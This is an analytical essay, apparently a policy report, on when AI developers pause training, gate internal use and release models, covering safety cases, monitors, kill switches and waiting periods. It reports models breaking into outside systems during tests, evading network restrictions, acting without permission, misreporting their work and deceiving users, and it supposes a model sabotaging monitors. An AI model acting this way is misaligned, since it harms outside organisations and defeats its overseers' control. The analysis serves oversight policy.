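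Quick tests also miss more problems than long ones. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months after its training ended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. No developer could repeat that at every checkpoint. Even tests of a finished model can miss a problem that depends on how long the model works. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for long tasks and gave to some of its staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

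### What stops a run, and who decides

The simplest reason to stop a run is that the model scores above a threshold before the matching safeguards are ready. A developer may also have to stop because it cannot show that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI could not show this for Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026, when it said "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", as quoted on the website of US Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

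The two rules place the burden of proof differently. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes two ways to argue that a system is safe enough: the model is too weak to do the harm, or the safeguards are good enough to prevent it. A developer that cannot rule out that the model could do the harm cannot make the first argument, so the run has to wait until the second is ready.

A model's behaviour can also stop a run without any test. OpenAI now halts work automatically if its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

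Published policies are a poor guide to what a company will do with a borderline result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies of twelve developers and found the commitments too vague to predict the companies' decisions. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted all its peers' best practices would have scored 54%. The policies were also clearer about release than about training. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns, but did not mention a similar power over training runs.

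The people who decide may also have a release date to meet. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

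Restarting is technically easy if the developer stopped only to improve its security, because it can load the last checkpoint and continue. If training has rewarded bad behaviour, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the problem, fix the tasks or scoring, and repeat the training from there. If the problem began on day 20 of RL and testers found it on day 34, the developer repeats two weeks of training. It also has to find out where it used the model's output, such as to generate training data or grade other models. OpenAI now recommends keeping track of these uses, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Deciding what evidence would show that the problem has gone is harder than any of these steps.

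### Testing a model that already has tools

During pre-training, the model only predicts text and cannot act, so a late result matters mostly because someone might steal the weights. Harmful actions become possible when RL with tools begins, so safeguards must be ready by then. If the gate falls on that day, the developer needs warning equal to the full preparation time $P$. If the gate falls a month into RL, the developer needs $P+1$ months. For a containment safeguard that takes five months to prepare, the warning would have to come six months before that later gate, when the model may not have existed.

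Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint two weeks into RL and tests it for another two weeks. If the model learned to break into other computers on day 10, it will have had both that ability and its tools for 18 days when the result arrives. When RL is shorter, the result may arrive after it has ended. The K2 Team's RL took 4.7 days, so a two-week test that began on the first day would have finished more than nine days after RL did.

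The test can also be the first dangerous use of tools, as it was in July 2026.

A safer order is to test the pre-trained model, give it a small amount of RL in a strictly isolated environment, test it again, and only then start the large run. OpenAI did something like this in August. The decision to start the large run still relies partly on a forecast, because that run may bring out abilities the small amount of RL did not.

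Monitoring can catch some of what testing misses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to its *Control Room*.

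Together, these steps could stop a model about an hour after the system flags a concern, whereas a test takes two weeks. An hour may still be too long for a model that can attack many computers at once, and monitoring can respond to an ability only after the model begins to use it. The figures come from OpenAI, which has published no independent tests of the system or data on false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who led safety transparency at OpenAI until he left in 2026, described an incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent.

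### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused four sets of work between July and October, and each pause covered something different.

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then went through the remaining jobs one by one. On 7 August it also paused work on Astra after the cyber finding, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that day.

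On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did not give the dates, but the pause must have fallen between the July attack and the announcement. During the pause the company hardened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more kinds of work. It was also building stronger isolation for any job that ran untrusted code, and separating its networks so that one compromised service could not reach the internet on its own. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first, while many Astra jobs waited.

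The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI said that before going ahead it would use smaller runs and tests to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not publish a passing score. The run restarted on 28 August, three weeks after the Astra finding and ten days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

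Just over three weeks later, on 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI responded with a wider pause that covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The safeguards that had satisfied the company in August were evidently incomplete.

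This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. It also tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting work down. RL and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, without internet access during training. The company said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest standard for restarting, because it allows routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice.

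Outsiders learned of the restart only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several new weaknesses that they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

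| Work that stopped | When | What OpenAI did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | From July, job by job | Restricted the way models run code; reviewed each job |
| RL on models meant for deployment | Two weeks, before 18 August | Hardened and attacked its environments; widened monitoring |
| Largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Ran smaller training runs and tests |
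| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repaired weaknesses; improved monitoring and shutdown |

Each pause was short, but OpenAI took about two and a half months, from mid-July to 1 October, to reach containment it considered good enough to train its frontier models after the September incident. To have that containment in place before the July tests, it would have had to start by about the end of April. The two employees had raised their concerns months before the attack, so their warning may have come early enough. A forecast of the models' capabilities would have helped only if the executives had been willing to delay the tests.

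### The September guidelines for safety cases

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI published guidelines on the evidence a developer should have before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new levels of ability make AI harder to assess than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. The company said it was already putting the guidelines into practice.

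The document for a run has to cover protection through alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should look for faulty RL tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour. According to The Indian Express, they should set specific thresholds for test recognition that would block a run. The guidelines do not cover internal or external use of the finished model.

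According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, someone from another team would look for holes in the document's argument, independently estimate the risk and write a dissenting report. The training team has to answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run also answers for its safety in performance reviews.

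The vetoes are most useful if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If their judgements are independent, at least one spots it 87.5% of the time. If they all rely on the same document and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 50%. The dissenting report may matter more than the third veto, because it gives all three reviewers evidence that the training team did not choose. Vetoes also stop good runs. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound cases, three independent reviewers together block about 27% of them.

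Mowshowitz supports multiple vetoes but would spread them more widely. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he suggests including the board and members of the technical staff, so that a single level of management does not hold all the power. He would also treat a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up. This is sensible because an unsuccessful attempt still shows that the alignment part of the argument has failed. He doubts that the whole list would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

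Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not dismiss a serious alert in time. Under the September guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit. A new security hole that undermines the safety case should also trigger a plan to pause every run that relies on that case.

By November, OpenAI was using software to enforce its safety-case approvals. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and Control Room checks whether the job may continue before the model produces more output, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. These checks make it harder for a hurried team to skip the gate, but they cannot detect a weak safety case that reviewers have approved.

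### What a pause costs

OpenAI has not published the total cost of its pauses, but it wrote that meeting the new standards had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research.

Idle hardware is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose a cluster costs $20 billion and the developer writes it off evenly over five years:

$$\frac{\$20\text{ billion}}{5\times365}\approx\$11\text{ million a day}$$

Two idle weeks would cost about $153 million. If the developer put three-quarters of the cluster to other work, the cost would fall to about $38 million. An 11-day pause like the one in September would cost $121 million with the whole cluster idle, or $30 million with three-quarters of it doing other work. The write-off is only a rough estimate of what the chips could have earned, since the developer has already paid for them and chip time may be worth more during a shortage.

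OpenAI had many other uses for its chips that autumn. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing. A developer might not be able to switch a training cluster to serving customers within days, but safety tests and small training runs can use some of it immediately.

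The new safeguards have a continuing cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that models use while they produce output. If half of the $20 billion cluster is doing monitored work, the extra computing costs about $1.1 million a day, or nearly $100 million over a 90-day run, which is within the cost range for two idle weeks. A false alarm that paused a run for half an hour would cost much less, about $230,000 even if the run filled the whole cluster.

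A pause probably costs a developer more in lost time against rivals than in idle chips. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows by 5% to 8% in two weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model would add $5 billion a year to revenue. If the pause delays its release by two weeks, the developer would lose about $190 million in revenue, and more if customers switch to a rival and stay there. The delay may be shorter than the pause if other work, such as preparing data or testing, can continue during it.

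PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August slowdown with what it portrays as a speedup at Meta. OpenAI later said a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Siddiqui reports that by September, Altman was talking to staff about a voluntary pause with other companies.

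In February, Anthropic had used a similar argument when it withdrew its promise to pause training, saying that a pause by one careful developer could leave the field to less careful ones. In August it still thought a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The argument is stronger against a year's delay than against an 11-day one, which is short compared with a lead of a few months.

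### Whether to finish a half-finished run

When a training run is half done, finishing it gets the company a whole model for half the original cost, because the other half is already spent. This gives executives an apparently strong reason to continue, but the comparison does not include the risk of continuing or the value of the unfinished model.

Suppose a run has used $500 million of computing and needs another $500 million. The finished model would earn $3 billion, while the current checkpoint would be worth $200 million as a starting point for something else. Finishing is then worth $2.3 billion more than stopping, ignoring any harm. If continuing could cause $20 billion of damage, finishing is worthwhile only when the chance of that damage is below 11.5%. The $500 million already spent does not affect the calculation.

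If the developer expected to pay for only a quarter of the damage, it would accept a chance of up to 46%. Mowshowitz argues that some expected damage is acceptable if it is limited and the developer pays for it in full. He quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI started by assuming that its RL had to take place and then tried to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow RL only if the company could guarantee no interference with other people's systems. This is a gate in the strict sense, since work stops unless the developer meets the condition.

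The developer can also pause the run and finish it later, which is usually the more relevant alternative. On the figures above, a two-week pause would cost at most about $345 million, from $153 million of idle hardware and $190 million of delayed revenue. For possible damage of $20 billion, the pause is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that damage by at least about 1.7 percentage points.

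A long pause is different, because a half-finished run loses value as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a new run could match the finished model for half the original computing after

$$\frac{\ln2}{\ln3}\approx0.63\text{ years}$$

or about seven and a half months. By then, starting again would cost no more than completing the old run, assuming that the old run could not adopt the new methods. A run that is 90% complete would keep its advantage for about two years. A developer waiting for a safeguard that takes 20 months might therefore do better to abandon a run at the halfway point.

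Pre-training is usually worth keeping even when a developer decides not to release the resulting model. When OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model deceived users more often than its predecessor, the company hoped to use the same pre-trained model for further RL runs, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. It lost the product of one RL stage but kept months of pre-training.

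## Internal use and public release

A developer can use a finished model internally months before selling it. Staff can use a model as soon as it runs well, but a release also needs misuse filters and enough chips to serve the public. Internal use and public release therefore need separate gates. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by doing so, according to Tech Trenches. If staff used the model during those months, any safeguard that was ready only on release day came four months late for the hazards of internal use.

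### Why internal use needs its own gate

The public gets narrow access to a model, usually through a filtered chat window or paid interface. Staff are far fewer and more trustworthy, but they can connect the model to the company's code and infrastructure. Filters that block public requests for weapon designs do little about a model that exceeds its instructions on an internal server. ITHome reports that OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring during internal use. The company watches in particular for attempts to get round security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

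Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it quickly. When a research model reached a public chatbot on 20 September 2026, the alert came after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had meant to keep that model's training environment offline. A model in internal use could reach much more in that time.

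Rules that apply only at release do not cover these hazards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations during 2026. All of these cases happened during tests, so filters on a public product would not have stopped them. Google disclosed its case in September, four months after the attacks and only after a newspaper asked about it. Amodei recalls that Anthropic long argued for mandatory risk assessments of commercially released models, and he now wants the law to cover training and internal deployment too, according to La Nación.

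At the internal gate, the exposure date is usually the day of the gate, so the warning needed equals the whole preparation time. A developer can shorten the warning needed by opening access in steps. Johnson reports that Anthropic did this with one frontier model in 2026, limiting the model's use while the company continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. A developer might first allow conversation without tools, then coding in an isolated environment, then work on the company's own repositories. If full monitoring takes five months to build and the model spends two months in isolation first, the warning needed falls from five months to three.

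### Astra's 27 days

A developer has little time to act when its first warning is a test result, as happened with OpenAI's Astra model. On 2 August 2026, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, each of which took about $2,000 of computing, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). Its researchers were therefore already giving the model difficult work. Four days later, after a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its earlier models had reached only the High level, according to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026).

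| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the public warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | OpenAI publishes Astra's mathematical results | −5 |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical | 0 |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical | 25 |
| 3 September | Limited rollout begins | 27 |
| 20 September | A research model gets round OpenAI's network restrictions | 44 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training with rebuilt containment | 55 |

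According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the Critical classification means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model at this level needs safeguards during development, so the warning about internal hazards came after the exposure date. OpenAI took about two and a half months to rebuild its containment. To have it ready by 2 August, the company would have had to start by mid-May, before it had the test results that prompted the August announcement.

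OpenAI had 27 days of warning before the release. Rigsby's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* describes several weeks of extra safety and security work and tighter controls on the released model. By comparison, outsiders spent about two months attacking a prototype of Anthropic's filter. OpenAI could probably prepare faster because it already had safeguards for High models to build on. A company without them would have needed a forecast many months earlier.

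Other organisations had 27 days from the first public hint, and two from the formal classification, to prepare for a model that could find vulnerabilities in their software. That is too little time for most patching. If OpenAI's controls worked, organisations did not need every patch in place on 3 September, but they depended on those controls wherever they had not yet patched.

### Releases held back

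OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It shelved the release on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout of the previous Astra began. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint. It also gave up less often on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, since training a model to persist can also make it more likely to push past a limit.

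OpenAI didn't need a forecast to protect customers in this case, because the tests found the problem before the release date and withholding a model takes no preparation. The decision also cost OpenAI less than it might have, because the company already had a strong model on sale. OpenAI was under outside pressure too, since Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would withhold a flagship model if it had nothing to sell in its place.

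Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain also said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This suggests a lower bar for internal use, which makes sense for misuse because staff are easier to vet than the public. But for a model that exceeds its authority, the internal bar should be higher, because the model can do more damage with access to internal systems than in a customer's chat window.

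Anthropic has held back releases on a different condition, the quality of its misuse classifiers. It paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson quotes Amodei. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and other reports tied the pause to the model whose pre-training had slipped to January. Amodei describes the two delays as separate, and the release pause applies to models that Anthropic has already trained.

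The pause did not stop every launch. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, according to Tech Trenches, so the pause presumably covers newer or more capable models. It lasts until Anthropic decides that the classifiers have improved. Eight weeks earlier, the company had completed its goal of world-class internal red-teaming. Better red-teamers may have found more holes, in which case the testing worked but Anthropic learned the results late. Google, meanwhile, launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

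### Waiting before a model helps build the next

An internal gate can also restrict one use of a model while allowing others. Amodei is most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. He thinks models cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Anthropic is therefore experimenting with a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, nobody may use the model for research to make future models more capable. Safety work, such as alignment and security, can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

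Amodei wants American law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more powerful model can help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, Freedom Bunker reports. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

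The cost of waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it makes research $s$ times as fast as its predecessor does, then a wait of $w$ days delays the next model by

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

because researchers can still use the old model in the meantime. With $s=1.3$, a 14-day wait costs about three days and a 90-day wait about 21. With $s=2$, they cost 7 and 45 days. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed has a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches. Several models contributed to that gain, so a single new model probably adds less than a doubling. Anthropic's experiment may therefore cost it only a few days per model.

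The wait has more effect as self-improvement speeds up. Suppose the current model needs four months to produce its successor, each new model works twice as fast as the one before, and research speed is the only limit. The last assumption exaggerates the danger, because real training runs take time however good the researchers are. The table shows when each new model would be ready, in months from the start.

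| New model | No wait | Half-month wait | Three-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 7.75 | 8.75 | 12.0 |

Without a wait, the intervals between models keep shrinking, and even an endless series of models would be ready before month 8. A three-month wait delays the fifth model by more than four months. But it does not guarantee three months between models, because older models that have completed their wait keep working on new ones. By the fifth model, the interval is down to one month and still shrinking. A law meant to give people time to study each model before the next would also need to set a minimum interval between models.

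### What testers can learn in that time

Two weeks is enough for about one round of the tests that the Frontier Model Forum describes for models near a threshold. Developers can run many tests at once, so the number of tasks is a smaller problem than the length of each task. A failure that appears only in the second week of a long project would barely show up.

Rare failures take longer to find. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $r$ of its sessions, independently each time, then $n$ sessions without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, any $r$ above about $3/n$. Suppose staff run 500 closely monitored sessions a day. After 14 days without a failure they can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 2,300, and after 90 days one above 1 in 15,000. If the model then runs 20,000 research sessions a day, the highest rate consistent with the 14-day result would mean nearly nine failures a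 day, and the highest rate consistent with the 90-day result would mean one or two. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in monitored sessions as elsewhere, which may be false for a model that recognises tests.

A longer wait also leaves time to act on what testers find. If each attempt to correct a bad tendency takes about a month and has a 50% chance of success, a 90-day wait allows three attempts, which together give an 87.5% chance of correcting the problem. Two weeks is too short for even one attempt, so a developer that finds a flaw on day 10 has to extend the wait or proceed with the flaw.

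Outside testers have had from days to months. OpenAI worked on GPT-4 for six months after training, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the time for the company's safety tests had shrunk from months to days. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its findings a week later. A review of that length would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. But METR was studying the pace of a whole company's research, so a review of one model could be shorter.

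Outside testers also need access to the right material. OpenAI has agreed to share model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems with four outside organisations, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine some unreleased models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes such arrangements but says that the companies have not delivered the full, employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Developers should settle the terms of access before the waiting period starts, because testers who have to negotiate during it could lose much of a 14-day period.

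### Objections to the wait

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps to the 14 days. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone who checks the wait, logs which jobs used the new model or publishes the log. Amodei concedes in the essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A developer could probably solve this by using software like OpenAI's Control Room to block a new model from capabilities work, then showing the records to an auditor.

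The exemption for safety work is harder to enforce because some safety work also improves capabilities. For example, a better method for detecting cheating in RL tasks makes a model safer and also makes RL more effective. Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, though Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge it. The exemption also gives an unfamiliar model access to safety research, where sabotage would do the most harm. In its first two weeks, a model that wanted to escape oversight could try to weaken the next generation's monitors. But safety work is also the closest available test of how the model behaves as a researcher. A reasonable compromise would be to allow safety work only with full logging and human review of anything the model changes.

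A legal waiting period would also need a definition of "significantly more powerful". A developer could train a series of models, each too small an advance to trigger the rule. It could also use an unfinished checkpoint in research before the official end of training. Regulators could prevent both by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full waiting period, and by starting the waiting period when a checkpoint first passes a test.

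Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's proposal gives too much power to an unchecked regulator and that large companies would write rules to suit themselves, according to Freedom Bunker. Some safety researchers and members of Congress instead think the plan is too weak, Common Dreams reports. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

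The worry about large companies applies less to the wait than to audits and compulsory testing, which cost a small company a larger share of its money. If the rule applied only to models well beyond the existing frontier, a company catching up would not have to wait. Casar's criticism is stronger, because the worked example shows that models can keep improving quickly under a 90-day wait. The wait can slow recursive self-improvement, but the decision whether to stop it has to be made some other way.

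### Staged access

A developer that releases a model in stages can postpone the exposure date without forecasting anything. If the hazard arises only with general access, each month of limited access reduces the warning needed by a month. If a filter takes five months to build and the first stage lasts three, the developer needs two months' warning instead of five. If the first stage lasts five months, the developer needs no warning. It can also learn from the early users, whose requests are more varied than its tests.

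This works only if the early users keep outsiders from using the model. If each organisation with access has a 1% chance a month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach over three months is 26% with ten organisations and 95% with a hundred. Tech Trenches reports that the April breach of Mythos Preview happened on the day Anthropic announced the model. Such a breach is less serious than theft of the weights, because the developer can cut off the intruder's access once it notices the breach.

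Another kind of staging gives the public a weaker version. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, because it feared misuse of the full one. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By August, however, two researchers had trained and published their own copy of the full-sized model, so the nine-month delay protected against misuse for at most about six months. Developers now more often offer a single model with filters for the public and fewer restrictions for vetted users. This keeps the most dangerous abilities from most people only if the filters work from the first day.

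A developer can give defenders early access to a model with cyber abilities. Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair holes in important software. If the wider release came in June, they had about two months' head start. That is enough time for companies that patch promptly, but many take a year or more. With Astra, OpenAI planned only days between release to the first organisations and release to paying users, which is long enough to notice a fault in the service but too short for widespread software repairs. After that, protection depended on the controls OpenAI had placed on the model.

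### Releasing the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. This has large benefits for research and competition, but the developer cannot later withdraw the model, monitor its use or add a filter. Users can also remove its built-in safeguards with a modest amount of further training. At this gate, only defences outside the developer count towards the preparation time, and those take longest. A vaccine takes about 11 months, and the slowest organisations take more than two years to patch their software.

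A mistake also lasts longer with open weights. Suppose a dangerous ability goes unnoticed at release and causes $100 million of damage a month. With a closed model, the developer notices and cuts off access after two weeks, which limits the damage to about $50 million. With open weights, the damage continues for 11 months until an outside defence is ready, and reaches $1.1 billion. The chance of missing a danger would have to be 22 times lower with open weights for the expected damage to be the same.

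The forecast also has to cover improvements that other people will make to the model. Ivanov found that open models keep improving even at a constant pre-training loss, presumably because developers get better at post-training. Someone who downloads a model today can apply next year's methods to its pre-trained version. A developer therefore has to judge how dangerous the model could become over several years, because a test on release day only measures what people can get from it at that time.

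Open models also limit how long a closed developer can protect anyone by withholding a model. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Amodei says Chinese developers, several of which publish their weights, are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the leading American companies. If a company withholds a model for a year and an open model with the same abilities appears after three months, the last nine months protect very few people.

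If open models follow closed ones after a lag of $\lambda$ months, outside defenders who take $P$ months to prepare need a warning roughly $P-\lambda$ months before the first closed model with the ability comes out.

| Defence outside the developer | Preparation | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | 11 months | 8 months' warning | 5 months' warning | None |
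| Patches at slow organisations | 24 months | 21 months' warning | 18 months' warning | 12 months' warning |

The lag estimates come from general benchmarks, and open models may be further behind in a specialised ability such as writing exploits. If a closed developer withholds a model completely, rivals cannot train on its answers, which may lengthen the lag. But GPT-2's imitators needed only the published description of the method and some rented computing power.

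A developer of open models that is behind the frontier can see from closed models roughly what its own will soon be able to do. At the average lag, this gives it about three months' notice without a forecast of its own. It can use that time to remove dangerous material from the training data or to decide not to publish the weights, but a new vaccine would still take eight months longer than that.

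## Who can hold a model back, and when they must be told

A developer that learns of a danger in time may still decide to go ahead. Outsiders can stop the developer only if they hear about the model early enough and have the power to block it. At the end of 2026, hardly any outsiders had both early notice and the power to block a model.

### Current rules at each gate

The table covers the main European and American rules and the developers' own frameworks. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries use Version 2 and Version 3.0 of their frameworks, respectively, which are the editions METR compared in December 2025. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had said it would rewrite its framework.

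| Gate | Rule | Who must hear, and when | Forecast or test result | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying compute | None of these | Nobody | Neither | The developer |
| Starting pre-training | EU AI Act | European Commission, within two weeks of the developer learning that the run will pass $10^{25}$ calculations | Forecast of computing | The developer |
| Starting pre-training | EU code of practice | EU AI Office, within five business days of the developer completing its safety framework, which is due four weeks after the notice above and at least two weeks before release | Forecast of when a model will pass the next risk tier | The developer |
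| Starting pre-training | Anthropic's practice | Its Responsible Scaling Officer, before a more powerful run | Forecast | Anthropic |
| Continuing a run | OpenAI's framework | An internal advisory group | Test result | OpenAI's leaders |
| Continuing a run | Google DeepMind's framework | Government authorities, with no deadline, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk | Test result, with a safety margin | Google DeepMind |
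| Internal use | California's SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The developer's risk assessment | The developer |
| Public release | California's SB 53 | The public, by the day of release | Assessment of the finished model | The developer |
| Public release | EU AI Act and code | EU AI Office, by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | Test results and risk estimates | The Commission, within the EU |

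The EU notice is the only legal duty here that a forecast alone can trigger. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts today's frontier runs at about $10^{27}$ calculations, so a 90-day run passes the EU's threshold on its first day. A developer that waited until then could notify the Commission as late as day 15. The Commission's guidelines reduce this delay by expecting developers to estimate the total before a large run begins. But the Commission learns little about danger from the notice, because every frontier run passes the threshold.

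The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice goes further and requires forecasts. The code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must define tiers of risk, including at least one their model has not yet reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a date range or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. The regulator therefore receives a forecast of dangerous capabilities, but the code does not set a probability at which anyone must act.

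Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or recall a model. These powers apply to the European market, so an American developer could keep training a model and using it in the United States while it argued with the Commission about selling it in the EU.

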